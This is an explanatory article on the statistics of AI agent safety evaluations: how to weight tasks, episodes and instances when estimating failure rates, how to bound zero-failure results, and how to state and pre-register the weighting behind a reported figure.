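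The same calculation works for episodes clustered by task. At the pooled failure rate of 25%, we would expect 22.5 failures on task 1 of the invented table and 7.5 on task 2. The actual counts are 9 and 21, so the differences are −13.5 and +13.5, and the clustered standard error is √(2 × 13.5²) / 120, or about 16 points. Treating all 120 episodes as independent gives 4 points. Even 16 points is probably too low, because the method tends to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters, and two is far too few.

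### Evidence that attempts resemble each other

An AI system's repeated attempts at one task often give the same result. In METR's time-horizon data, systems usually attempt each task eight times. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of attempts, the system either succeeded every time or failed every time. Their baseline model, which assumes that all attempts are independent and that its estimated success rates are correct, predicted about 60%.

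The gap could come from differences in difficulty between tasks, even if no attempt influences the next, because the baseline gives a system the same chance of success on every task of a given length. Suppose a system always solves one hour-long task and never solves another. Eight attempts at either task will always have the same result, but a model that assigns both tasks a 50% chance of success predicts this less than 1% of the time. Whatever the cause of the gap, eight attempts at one task provide less evidence about hour-long tasks in general than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

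Nguyen and Fithian's second model allows for this by including a correlation ρ between attempts by the same system at the same task. If every pair of attempts has this correlation, n attempts are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, the same expression as in the mixed-effects weights described earlier. METR tried a similar adjustment with a fixed correlation of 0.1, which makes eight attempts worth 4.7. If the correlation were 0.5, they would be worth only 1.8.

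### When no episode fails

Safety evaluations often find no failures. The variance formula r(1 − r)/n then gives a standard error of zero, however few episodes there were. Milletarì and Kundu warn that an estimated standard error of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is exactly zero or one.

A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became implausible. If every episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of 300 clean episodes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

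p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit, and dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives almost the same answer. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes the standard exact interval for a proportion, the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its usual two-sided form has an upper limit of 1.2% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Now suppose that 270 of the clean episodes were on one task and 30 on another, with true failure rates p₁ and p₂. The limit must cover every pair of rates for which the clean record has a chance of at least 5%:

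(1 − p₁)²⁷⁰ (1 − p₂)³⁰ ≥ 0.05.

The task-weighted rate is (p₁ + p₂)/2. Raising either rate by the same amount has the same effect on this average, but raising p₁ makes the record far less likely because it affects 270 episodes instead of 30. The highest average therefore has p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%, which makes the average 4.8%.

For the episode-weighted rate, 0.9p₁ + 0.1p₂, the highest value that satisfies the same condition has p₁ = p₂ = 0.99%. The 1% limit therefore holds even if the tasks have different failure rates. Other ways of dividing the 300 episodes give these limits:

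| Clean episodes on the two tasks | Limit on episode-weighted rate | Limit on task-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 270 and 30 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 299 and 1 | 1.0% | 47.5% |

In the last row, half of the task-weighted rate rests on a single episode.

The upper limit is even higher for a claim that covers untested tasks. Suppose the evaluator draws ten tasks at random, runs 30 episodes on each and sees no failures. In the worst case, the model always fails on some tasks and never fails on the others, so repeating a task adds no information and the evaluator has only ten observations. The upper limit on the mean failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%. With one episode on each of 300 random tasks, and again no failures, it would be 1%.

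### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

A time horizon has no simple formula for its standard error, so METR uses a *hierarchical bootstrap*. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the observed one, with replacement, so that some results appear several times and others not at all. METR's version does this at three levels:

1. Draw task families from the observed families.
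2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks.
3. For each chosen task, draw attempts.

METR then recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the time horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values forms the confidence interval. This interval often runs from about half the estimate to twice the estimate, so an estimate of 12 hours might have an interval from 6 to 24 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. Resampling can show how much the result depends on particular task families, but it can't add a kind of task that the test doesn't contain.

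Chandrahas's library resamples whole clusters and keeps all the results inside them. This is usually enough, because the differences between observed cluster averages already include the noise from the attempts. Resampling the attempts as well counts some of this noise twice. With many independent tasks, eight attempts at each and success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, resampling both would overstate the standard error by about 8%.

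Both methods need enough clusters. In the invented table, a bootstrap over two tasks would draw task 1 twice in a quarter of the resamples and task 2 twice in another quarter. The resampled rates would cluster around 10%, 40% and 70%, and the interval would cover most of the possible range. If no episode failed, no resampled dataset would contain a failure, so the interval would have zero width.

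### Square-root weights

An evaluator may accept a slightly wrong weighting to reduce noise. Suppose the target is the mean failure rate of two tasks with equal weight, and the evaluator has 90 episodes of one task and 30 of the other. Equal weights match the target but give half the weight to only 30 episodes. Weighting the tasks by their episode counts (75% and 25%) reduces the noise but introduces *bias*, which is the gap between the estimate's expected value and the target. Weighting by the square roots of the counts gives weights in between, about 63% and 37%.

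The typical total error is the square root of the variance plus the squared bias. The first task has a failure rate of 10% in both columns below, while the second has a rate of 18% or 70%:

| Weights | Error if the rates are 10% and 18% | Error if the rates are 10% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Square root | 3.4 points | 8.8 points |
| By episodes | 3.6 points | 15.3 points |

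Square-root weights give the lowest error when the tasks have similar failure rates, because the bias is then small. When the rates are far apart, the bias outweighs the reduction in noise, and equal weights are better. The evaluator doesn't know the true rates in advance, so an evaluator who chooses square-root weights assumes that the rates are fairly close.

METR's square-root weights for task families rely on a similar assumption. Compared with equal weight per family, they reduce the influence of an unusual task that forms its own family, while still keeping a large family from dominating the result. No single exponent would be best for every set of tasks.

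### Precision weighting

*Precision weighting* takes the same idea further by weighting each group's rate by one divided by its variance. If the groups share one true rate, this gives the most precise weighted average. If they don't, it can give a precise estimate of an average other than the one we want. In the invented table, if we ignore the difference between A and B, task 1's 10% has a variance of 0.09/90 = 0.001 and task 2's 70% has a variance of 0.21/30 = 0.007. Task 1 therefore gets seven eighths of the weight, and the average is 17.5%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. This average is lower than any of the five in the table. Rates near zero have low variances, so precision weighting tends to favour the tasks on which the system rarely fails. A task with no observed failures has an estimated variance of zero and would get all the weight.

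Mixed-effects models also include the variance between groups, which makes the weights more equal. But the weights still depend on how much data the evaluator collects. With the within-task correlation of 0.05 used earlier, and failure rates that stay at 10% and 70%, the average changes with the number of episodes:

| Episodes on tasks 1 and 2 | Weight of task 1 | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
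| 9 and 3 | 70% | 28% |
| 90 and 30 | 57% | 36% |
| 900 and 300 | 51% | 39% |

The agents are equally reliable in all three rows. The average rises only because more episodes reduce the noise within each task, so the model weights the tasks more equally.

### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

A *hierarchical model* estimates each task's failure rate together with the distribution of rates across tasks. It moves each task's observed rate towards the overall mean, more strongly for tasks with few episodes. This *shrinkage* usually makes the estimates more accurate on average, because an extreme rate from a handful of episodes is often partly due to luck.

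The NIST study uses models of this kind, called *generalized linear mixed models*. In NIST's examples, these models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, but with narrower confidence intervals. The added precision depends on further assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between questions.

Shrinkage can hide a rare but dangerous task. Suppose an agent fails 5% of 100 episodes on each of nine tasks, and 3 of 5 episodes on a tenth. The equal-weight average is 10.5%. Assume that true failure rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across tasks and that the outcome of a single episode has a variance of 0.09. The precision-weighted average is then 7.3%, and shrinkage reduces the estimate for the tenth task from 60% to 26%.

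If the tenth task makes up half of real use and the other nine share the rest equally, the observed rates give an overall failure rate of 32.5%, and the shrunken rates give 16%. Averaging the ten shrunken rates gives 7.3% again, so weighting the tasks equally after shrinking doesn't restore the 10.5%. The lower estimates are reasonable if the evaluator has no reason to think the tenth task differs from the others. If the evaluator ran it only five times because its failures are expensive or dangerous, it probably does differ. A statistical model that includes the type of task would instead shrink the tenth task's rate towards those of similar tasks. With 100 episodes, that rate would hardly shrink.

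*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes UK AISI's software for fitting hierarchical models. In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%. The hierarchical model's overall estimate lies midway between the two domains, and Luettgau and colleagues say that the pooled mean overestimates overall performance. This is true if the two domains should count equally. For a user who asks coding and reasoning questions in the same proportions as the test, 78% would be the better estimate.

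The equal-weight mean of 47% and 84% is 65.5%, but HiBayES averages on the log-odds scale, where their midpoint is about 68%. If the two domains are the whole population, their equal-weight mean has a standard error of about 0.7 points, because each domain has more than a thousand questions. The interval around HiBayES's overall estimate is much wider and spans the estimates for both domains, because that estimate also applies to other domains, and two domains provide little evidence about others.

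An evaluator can use a hierarchical model and still choose the weights. The model estimates a failure rate for each task or type of task, and the evaluator averages those rates using stated shares, such as 60% for task 1 and 40% for task 2. To get the uncertainty, the evaluator recalculates the average for many sets of rates that are plausible under the model. If the shares are uncertain, they should also vary between calculations.

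## How should an evaluator choose and justify a weighting?

The weights depend on what the failure rate is for, so no formula can determine them. Researchers disagree about how to choose them. Some match the weights to expected use, others count every kind of task or hazard equally, and others distrust averages and look at the worst-affected group.

### Weighting by expected use

A forecast of harm needs weights that match use, because how often people encounter failures depends on how they use the system. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, after reviewing 210 benchmarks. In 79% of them, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail proportion. The paper recommends combining these proportions with estimates of how often the tested situation occurs in real use. Two assistants that each leak data in response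 to 10% of manipulative requests have the same benchmark score, but if one receives ten times as many of these requests, it will leak data ten times as often.

But evaluators rarely know the shares before release. The shares also change afterwards, because users stop giving an agent the work it does badly and attackers look for that work.

Supporters of this position reply that an evaluator can use a range of shares instead of a single guess. *More Agents, More Reliable?* gives a formula for the range. If m of the M requests in a usage log are of one type, the expected share of that type lies between

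m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s sets how much influence prior assumptions can have. With s = 2, a log in which 6 of 10 requests are for task 1 gives a range of 50% to 67%, and one with 60 of 100 gives 59% to 61%. The second range is too narrow to use alone. It covers only the choice of prior assumptions, and a random sample of 100 requests has a standard error of about 5 points. Neither range allows for changes after release.

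The same paper applies its method to three AI agents that read chemical hazard statements and vote on the answer. With a fixed mix of simple and complex substances, the system's estimated failure rate spanned 2.6 percentage points. Letting the share of simple substances vary from 5% to 35% widened the span to 3.8 points. Limited evidence about the agents therefore contributed more to the span than uncertainty about the mix of substances in use, at least for this assumed range of shares and a test of only nine substances.

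### Equal weights

If nobody knows how people will use a system, equal weights avoid a forecast that nobody can check. They also keep the standard fixed, so evaluators can compare systems released years apart. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents at work, gives equal weight to six occupational domains, although it has 11 tasks in human resources and 23 in procurement and operations. Its stated reason is that an agent ready for production should be competent in every domain.

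Critics can answer that equal weights are also an assumption about use, which depends on where someone drew the boundaries. In *AlphaEval*, each human resources task counts about twice as much as each procurement task. In the invented table, the tasks' failure rates of 10% and 70% average 40%, but splitting task 2 into two variants that each fail 70% of the time would raise the average to 50%.

An evaluator can limit this problem by fixing the categories before writing the tests, for example by taking them from an existing list of hazards. The boundaries are still partly arbitrary, but they are the same for every system.

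With only two tasks, equal weighting also minimises the largest possible error. Whatever the true mix of use, the equal-weight average of 40% is at most 30 points from the true rate, and any other estimate could be further off. This doesn't generally hold for more than two tasks. If three tasks have failure rates of 0%, 0% and 90%, their mean of 30% could be wrong by 60 points, while an estimate of 45% could be wrong by at most 45.

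*AlphaEval* gives a weak argument for averaging domain scores. An agent that scores 96% in five domains and zero in the sixth averages 80%. If production requires competence in every domain, the lowest domain score is more informative than the average.

### Reporting the worst group

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.7% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Burnell recommends publishing such breakdowns alongside or instead of the average, which is a milder proposal than using the worst group's result as the headline figure.

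An evaluator can justify using the worst group's failure rate as the headline because no mix of the groups can have a higher overall rate. If an agent fails at most 5% of the time on each of ten hazards, its overall failure rate across those hazards cannot exceed 5%, even if attackers choose how often each one occurs.

However, the worst group's observed result is partly due to chance. Suppose an agent has a true failure rate of 10% on each of 20 tasks, and the evaluator runs 20 episodes on each. In nearly 60% of such tests, at least one task will have an observed failure rate of 25% or more. Dividing the results into more and smaller groups makes the worst result depend even more on chance. The worst group may also be so rare that it hardly affects anyone.

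To limit the effect of chance, the evaluator can name the groups in advance, require a minimum number of episodes for each, and test the worst group again on new episodes. The new episodes give a fair estimate because they were not used to select the group. Rarity is a stronger objection when failures do little harm than when one failure could kill someone.

The three positions conflict less when the evaluator has a specific decision to make. Weighting by expected use suits a product with known customers and mostly minor failures. Equal weights suit a public comparison of systems that have no single use. For severe harms, the evaluator should set a separate limit on each hazard, because common harmless tasks would otherwise dominate the average. A release decision can combine a use-weighted limit with hazard limits, although this requires more episodes.

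### From the decision to a formula

The evaluator should begin by naming the decision, the unit and the population. Clinical trials have a standard list for this purpose. Kahan and colleagues give five attributes that define an estimand, and each has a counterpart in a test of the mailbox agent:

| In a clinical trial | In a test of the mailbox agent |
|---|---|
| Population | Requests that customers will send in the next three months |
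| Treatment conditions | The agent's version, instructions, tools and filters |
| Endpoint | Whether the agent sends a confidential message to an outsider |
| Summary measure | A mean failure rate, or a difference or ratio between two systems |
| Events that interrupt treatment | Crashes, timeouts and episodes that someone stops early |

Cluster-randomised trials must also describe their population of clusters, and an AI evaluation likewise needs to describe its tasks as well as its episodes.

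The next step is to write the weights as a formula. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, recommends stating where the weights come from, at what level they apply and how they are normalised. Weights can apply within a task or between tasks. PRBench, a benchmark in the survey, gives each grading criterion within a task a weight from −10 to 10, so undesirable content lowers the task's score. OmegaUse-OfficeVal, another benchmark in the survey, weights whole tasks by how long they would take a human or by a proxy for their price.

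For the invented table, the formula could be

failure rate = Σₖ pₖ Σᵢ qᵢrᵢₖ,

where pₖ is the share of requests for task k, qᵢ is the share of the work that instance i does, and rᵢₖ is the failure rate in their cell. This assumes that every instance receives the same mix of tasks. If A will do most of task 1 and B most of task 2, each cell needs its own share.

The formula should also specify the order of the steps. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, calculates its main score for each task before averaging, because multiplying averaged components would give a different quantity. It then averages the task scores within each of three families and gives the families equal weight.

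The evaluator should record the formula before seeing any results, preferably in a public register, and then plan the episodes around it. For a fixed total, the standard error of the weighted average is smallest when the number of episodes on each task is proportional to

wₖ √(rₖ(1 − rₖ)),

where wₖ is the task's weight and rₖ its failure rate. With equal weights and failure rates of 10% and 70%, the best split of 120 episodes is about 48 and 72. A split of 60 and 60 is almost as good, with a standard error of 3.5 points in both cases, compared with 4.5 points for the 90 and 30 in the invented table. Since the evaluator doesn't know the failure rates in advance, counts proportional to the weights are a sensible plan.

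Rare hazards need an exception to proportional sampling. If a hazard makes up 1% of use, a proportional plan with 500 episodes tests it only five times. Even with no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 45%. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 episodes without a failure.

### Missing cells and excluded episodes

Evaluators also need a rule for missing results, and published rules differ. *InfoOrgBench* gives an overall average only to systems with results for all three families. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) rescales the weights of the aspects that graders could assess to make up for any they couldn't.

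Rescaling always produces a score but, like skipping an empty cell, it treats the missing result as equal to the average of the others. Suppose three aspects have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and an agent scores 4 and 5 out of 5 on the first two, but the third result is missing. The rescaled score is (0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.8 = 4.375, or 87.5%. Depending on the missing result, the full score could be from 70% to 90%. A report should give this range when it could affect the decision.

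In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers 89.6% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so 85.2% of the time. But Gemini's figure leaves out sycophancy, the hardest benchmark, because a different version of Gemini had answered those questions. Without sycophancy, Opus's rate would be about 94%, higher than Gemini's.

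The treatment of unreadable answers can also reverse a result. Gringras gave Gemini the same multiple-choice questions again through ReAct, a program that lets a model reason and call tools in several steps. The share of safe answers fell by 1.6 percentage points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and rose by 0.6 if they were left out. Publishing both figures shows readers how much the result depends on this rule.

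Finally, the evaluator should publish the number of failures and episodes in every cell, so that others can apply their own weights. Burnell cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Privacy and security can justify withholding prompts or transcripts, but they less often justify withholding a table of counts.

### The share at which a verdict changes

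Suppose a company will accept a failure rate of at most 30%. If task 1 makes up a share p of use, and the task rates are 10% and 70%, the overall rate is

10% × p + 70% × (1 − p) = 70% − 60% × p.

| Share of task 1 | Failure rate | Within the 30% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | No |
| 60% | 34% | No |
| 66.7% | 30% | Just |
| 75% | 25% | Yes |
| 90% | 16% | Yes |

The system meets the limit only if task 1 makes up at least two thirds of use. For two tasks with failure rates r₁ and r₂, where r₁ is below the limit L and r₂ above it, the share of task 1 at which the verdict changes is

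(r₂ − L) / (r₂ − r₁).

A company that knows the share is around 80% can stop there, but one that expects a share between 60% and 75% needs better usage data.

If task 1 makes up exactly two thirds of use, the estimated failure rate equals the 30% limit, and the true rate could be above or below it because of sampling error. If the company instead requires the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound to be below 30%, task 1 must make up about 75% of use.

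The 70% itself depends on the mix of instances, so other divisions of the work change the share that task 1 needs:

| Who does the work | Rate on task 1 | Rate on task 2 | Share of task 1 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in the test | 10% | 70% | 67% |
| A alone | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| A and B equally, if B fails 10% on task 1 | 10% | 65% | 64% |
| A and B equally, if B fails 40% on task 1 | 25% | 65% | 88% |
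| A and B equally, if B fails 60% on task 1 | 35% | 65% | No share is enough |

The last three rows differ only in B's unknown failure rate on task 1. Running B on task 1 for a few dozen episodes could probably settle this verdict, but more precise usage data can't.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) recommends a similar check for scores that combine ten mental abilities into a measure of general AI. Each report would give the equal-weight score and the range of scores under weights that favour more central abilities, and would flag differences above 10 points. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but the share at which the verdict changes is more useful for a decision, because a difference matters mainly when it crosses the company's limit, and even a 2-point difference can do that.

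### A study with 384 specifications

Weights are only one of an evaluator's choices. A *specification curve* repeats an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and displays all the results. Gringras used this method to study *scaffolds*, the software around a model that divides up its work, gives it tools or checks its answers. Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers from the six models, with and without three scaffolds. These were ReAct; a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviewed each draft answer; and map-reduce, which split each question into parts and combined the partial answers.

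Gringras registered the hypotheses and methods in advance and listed 29 choices that could affect the results. The main curve varied three of them: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and whether unreadable answers counted as unsafe. This gave 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. A broader, exploratory curve varied nine choices over five models and had 384 specifications.

Weighting itself wasn't one of the three choices in the main curve, and it is unclear whether it was one of the nine in the other curve. Leaving out a benchmark or model changes the weights, but it doesn't test how equal weight per benchmark compares with equal weight per answer.

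Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 main specifications, to between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds without a scaffold. Of the 384 exploratory specifications, 256 included map-reduce. It lowered the odds in 249 of those, and the decline was statistically significant in 233. Every specification uses answers from the same experiment, so these 233 results aren't independent confirmations.

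The result for the critic was much less stable. The main analysis found a statistically significant decline of 0.8 points in the share of safe answers, but about 74% of the exploratory specifications found a significant improvement.

Gringras pools the benchmarks by number of answers, but also publishes the change on each one. We can use those figures to calculate the effect of equal weighting:

| Change in safe answers, in points | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
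|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Pooled by number of answers | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| Equal weight per benchmark | −1.1 | −0.5 | −5.2 |

Equal weighting makes map-reduce look less harmful. It doesn't reverse the direction of any effect, but other weights could. The critic would appear to improve safety if BBQ, the social bias benchmark, had less than about 20% of the total weight and the other three benchmarks shared the rest equally. Map-reduce would appear to improve safety only if the refusal benchmark had more than about 58%, with the rest again shared equally. So the conclusion about map-reduce is fairly robust, while the conclusion about the critic depends on how much social bias matters compared with the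 other problems.

Averaging over models also hides opposite effects. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus's share of safe answers by 16.8 points and raised Meta's Llama 4's share by 18.8, so the average hardly moved. A developer who uses only one of these models needs that model's result.

### When one headline number is defensible

A single failure rate is enough if the decision concerns one stated population, the failures do similar amounts of harm, and every plausible weighting leads to the same decision. A company that expects task 1 to make up 80% to 90% of use, with use divided between A and B as in the test, could report one rate and note that it stays below 30% throughout that range. An evaluator can also compare two systems with one number if the same system does better on every task.

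The condition that failures cause similar harm is hard to meet. A single rate that counts a rude reply and a leaked password equally is hard to use, whatever weights the tasks have. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

Gringras argues against using one overall safety score to decide whether to release a model. His evidence is a *generalizability coefficient*, which estimates how far differences between models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and he estimates it at 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.88). The calculation includes only five models, and the interval is too wide to tell whether the overall score is nearly useless or quite reliable. Gringras estimates that 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds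 would raise the coefficient to about 0.51. His argument applies to general claims about which model is safer, so a company with one fixed use can still estimate its own failure rate.

### Weights chosen after the results

An evaluator who has seen the results can often find a respectable reason for choosing the most flattering weights. Of the five averages in the invented table, only the episode-weighted 25% meets the 30% limit. A developer could defend it by saying that it counts every episode equally, without mentioning that 90 of the 120 episodes were on task 1, the easier task. The developer may believe this argument, but would probably have found it less convincing if task 1 had been the harder one.

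Splitting tasks, merging categories and excluding episodes can have the same effect as changing the weights, even if the evaluator never mentions weights. If the evaluator records the rules for these choices beforehand, any later change to suit the result will be detectable.

Some late changes are improvements. An earlier account of the scaffolding study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave 29.2% as the average share of non-sycophantic answers without a scaffold. The later paper gives 33.8%, mainly because Gringras had removed answers that came from the wrong version of Gemini, which scored 6%. The paper lists its exclusions and other departures from the registered plan, and reports that only one of its four predictions about particular benchmarks held.

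Suppose an evaluator plans to give task 1 a weight of 60%, but a new usage log then shows that the task makes up 80% of usage. Changing the weight to 80% lowers the overall failure rate from 34% to 22%, which reverses the verdict. The evaluator should publish both failure rates, along with the date and source of the new log.

### What reporting standards require

Official guidance is recent and mostly voluntary. NIST sought comments until March 31, 2026, on its draft AI 800-2, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In a comment on the draft, Princeton researchers summarise two of its practices as defining clear objectives and then choosing benchmarks that meet them. An evaluator could follow both and still report any of the five averages. The researchers also urge NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy alone is insufficient.

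A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests that try to break a model's safeguards and tests of AI agents, which are the evaluations where uneven numbers of attempts are most common. Many of its practices still apply to agents, and for agent tests it refers readers to the NIST draft and an example protocol from METR, among other sources.

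The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". That phrase does not specify what mix of cases a developer should use to measure accuracy.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes adding a measure of agreement between graders to EvalCards, a template for describing how an evaluation was done. It suggests a minimum of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system can be released, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation it surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Reporting agreement complements stating the weights, because an average of unreliable grades is unreliable even if the weights are well chosen.

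### A model statement

The following statement applies the procedure to the invented table. The company, its limit and its usage log are also invented.

> We tested whether a company may use instances A and B for tasks 1 and 2, given its limit of 30% failed episodes. An episode is one attempt at one task, and it fails if the agent discloses confidential information. We want to estimate the failure rate over the company's requests in the next three months. We weighted task 1 at 75% and task 2 at 25%, their shares of requests in the company's log for the past three months. We weighted A and B equally because the company will divide each kind of request equally between them. The failure rate is therefore 0.75 × (A1 + B1) / 2 + 0.25 × (A2 + B2) / 2, where A1 is A's failure rate on task 1, and so on. We recorded this formula before the first episode. A failed 9 of 90 episodes on task 1 and 5 of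 10 on task 2. B failed 16 of 20 episodes on task 2 and did not attempt task 1. No episode crashed, and we excluded none. Because B1 is missing, the combined failure rate could be anywhere from 20% to 57.5%, before sampling error. We can't conclude that A and B together meet the limit, because they do so only if B fails no more than about 27% of its attempts at task 1. A's failure rate alone is 20%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 11% to 29%, which applies only to further attempts at these two tasks. If task 1 made up between 60% and 90% of requests, A's rate would lie between 26% and 14%. At 60%, the confidence interval would reach 39%, so whether we can conclude that A meets the limit depends on the usage log. A's worst result is 50% on task 2, from only 10 episodes. Pooling all 120 episodes gives 25%, but we don't use this figure to judge the limit, because A ran five sixths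 of the episodes and will do only half of the work.
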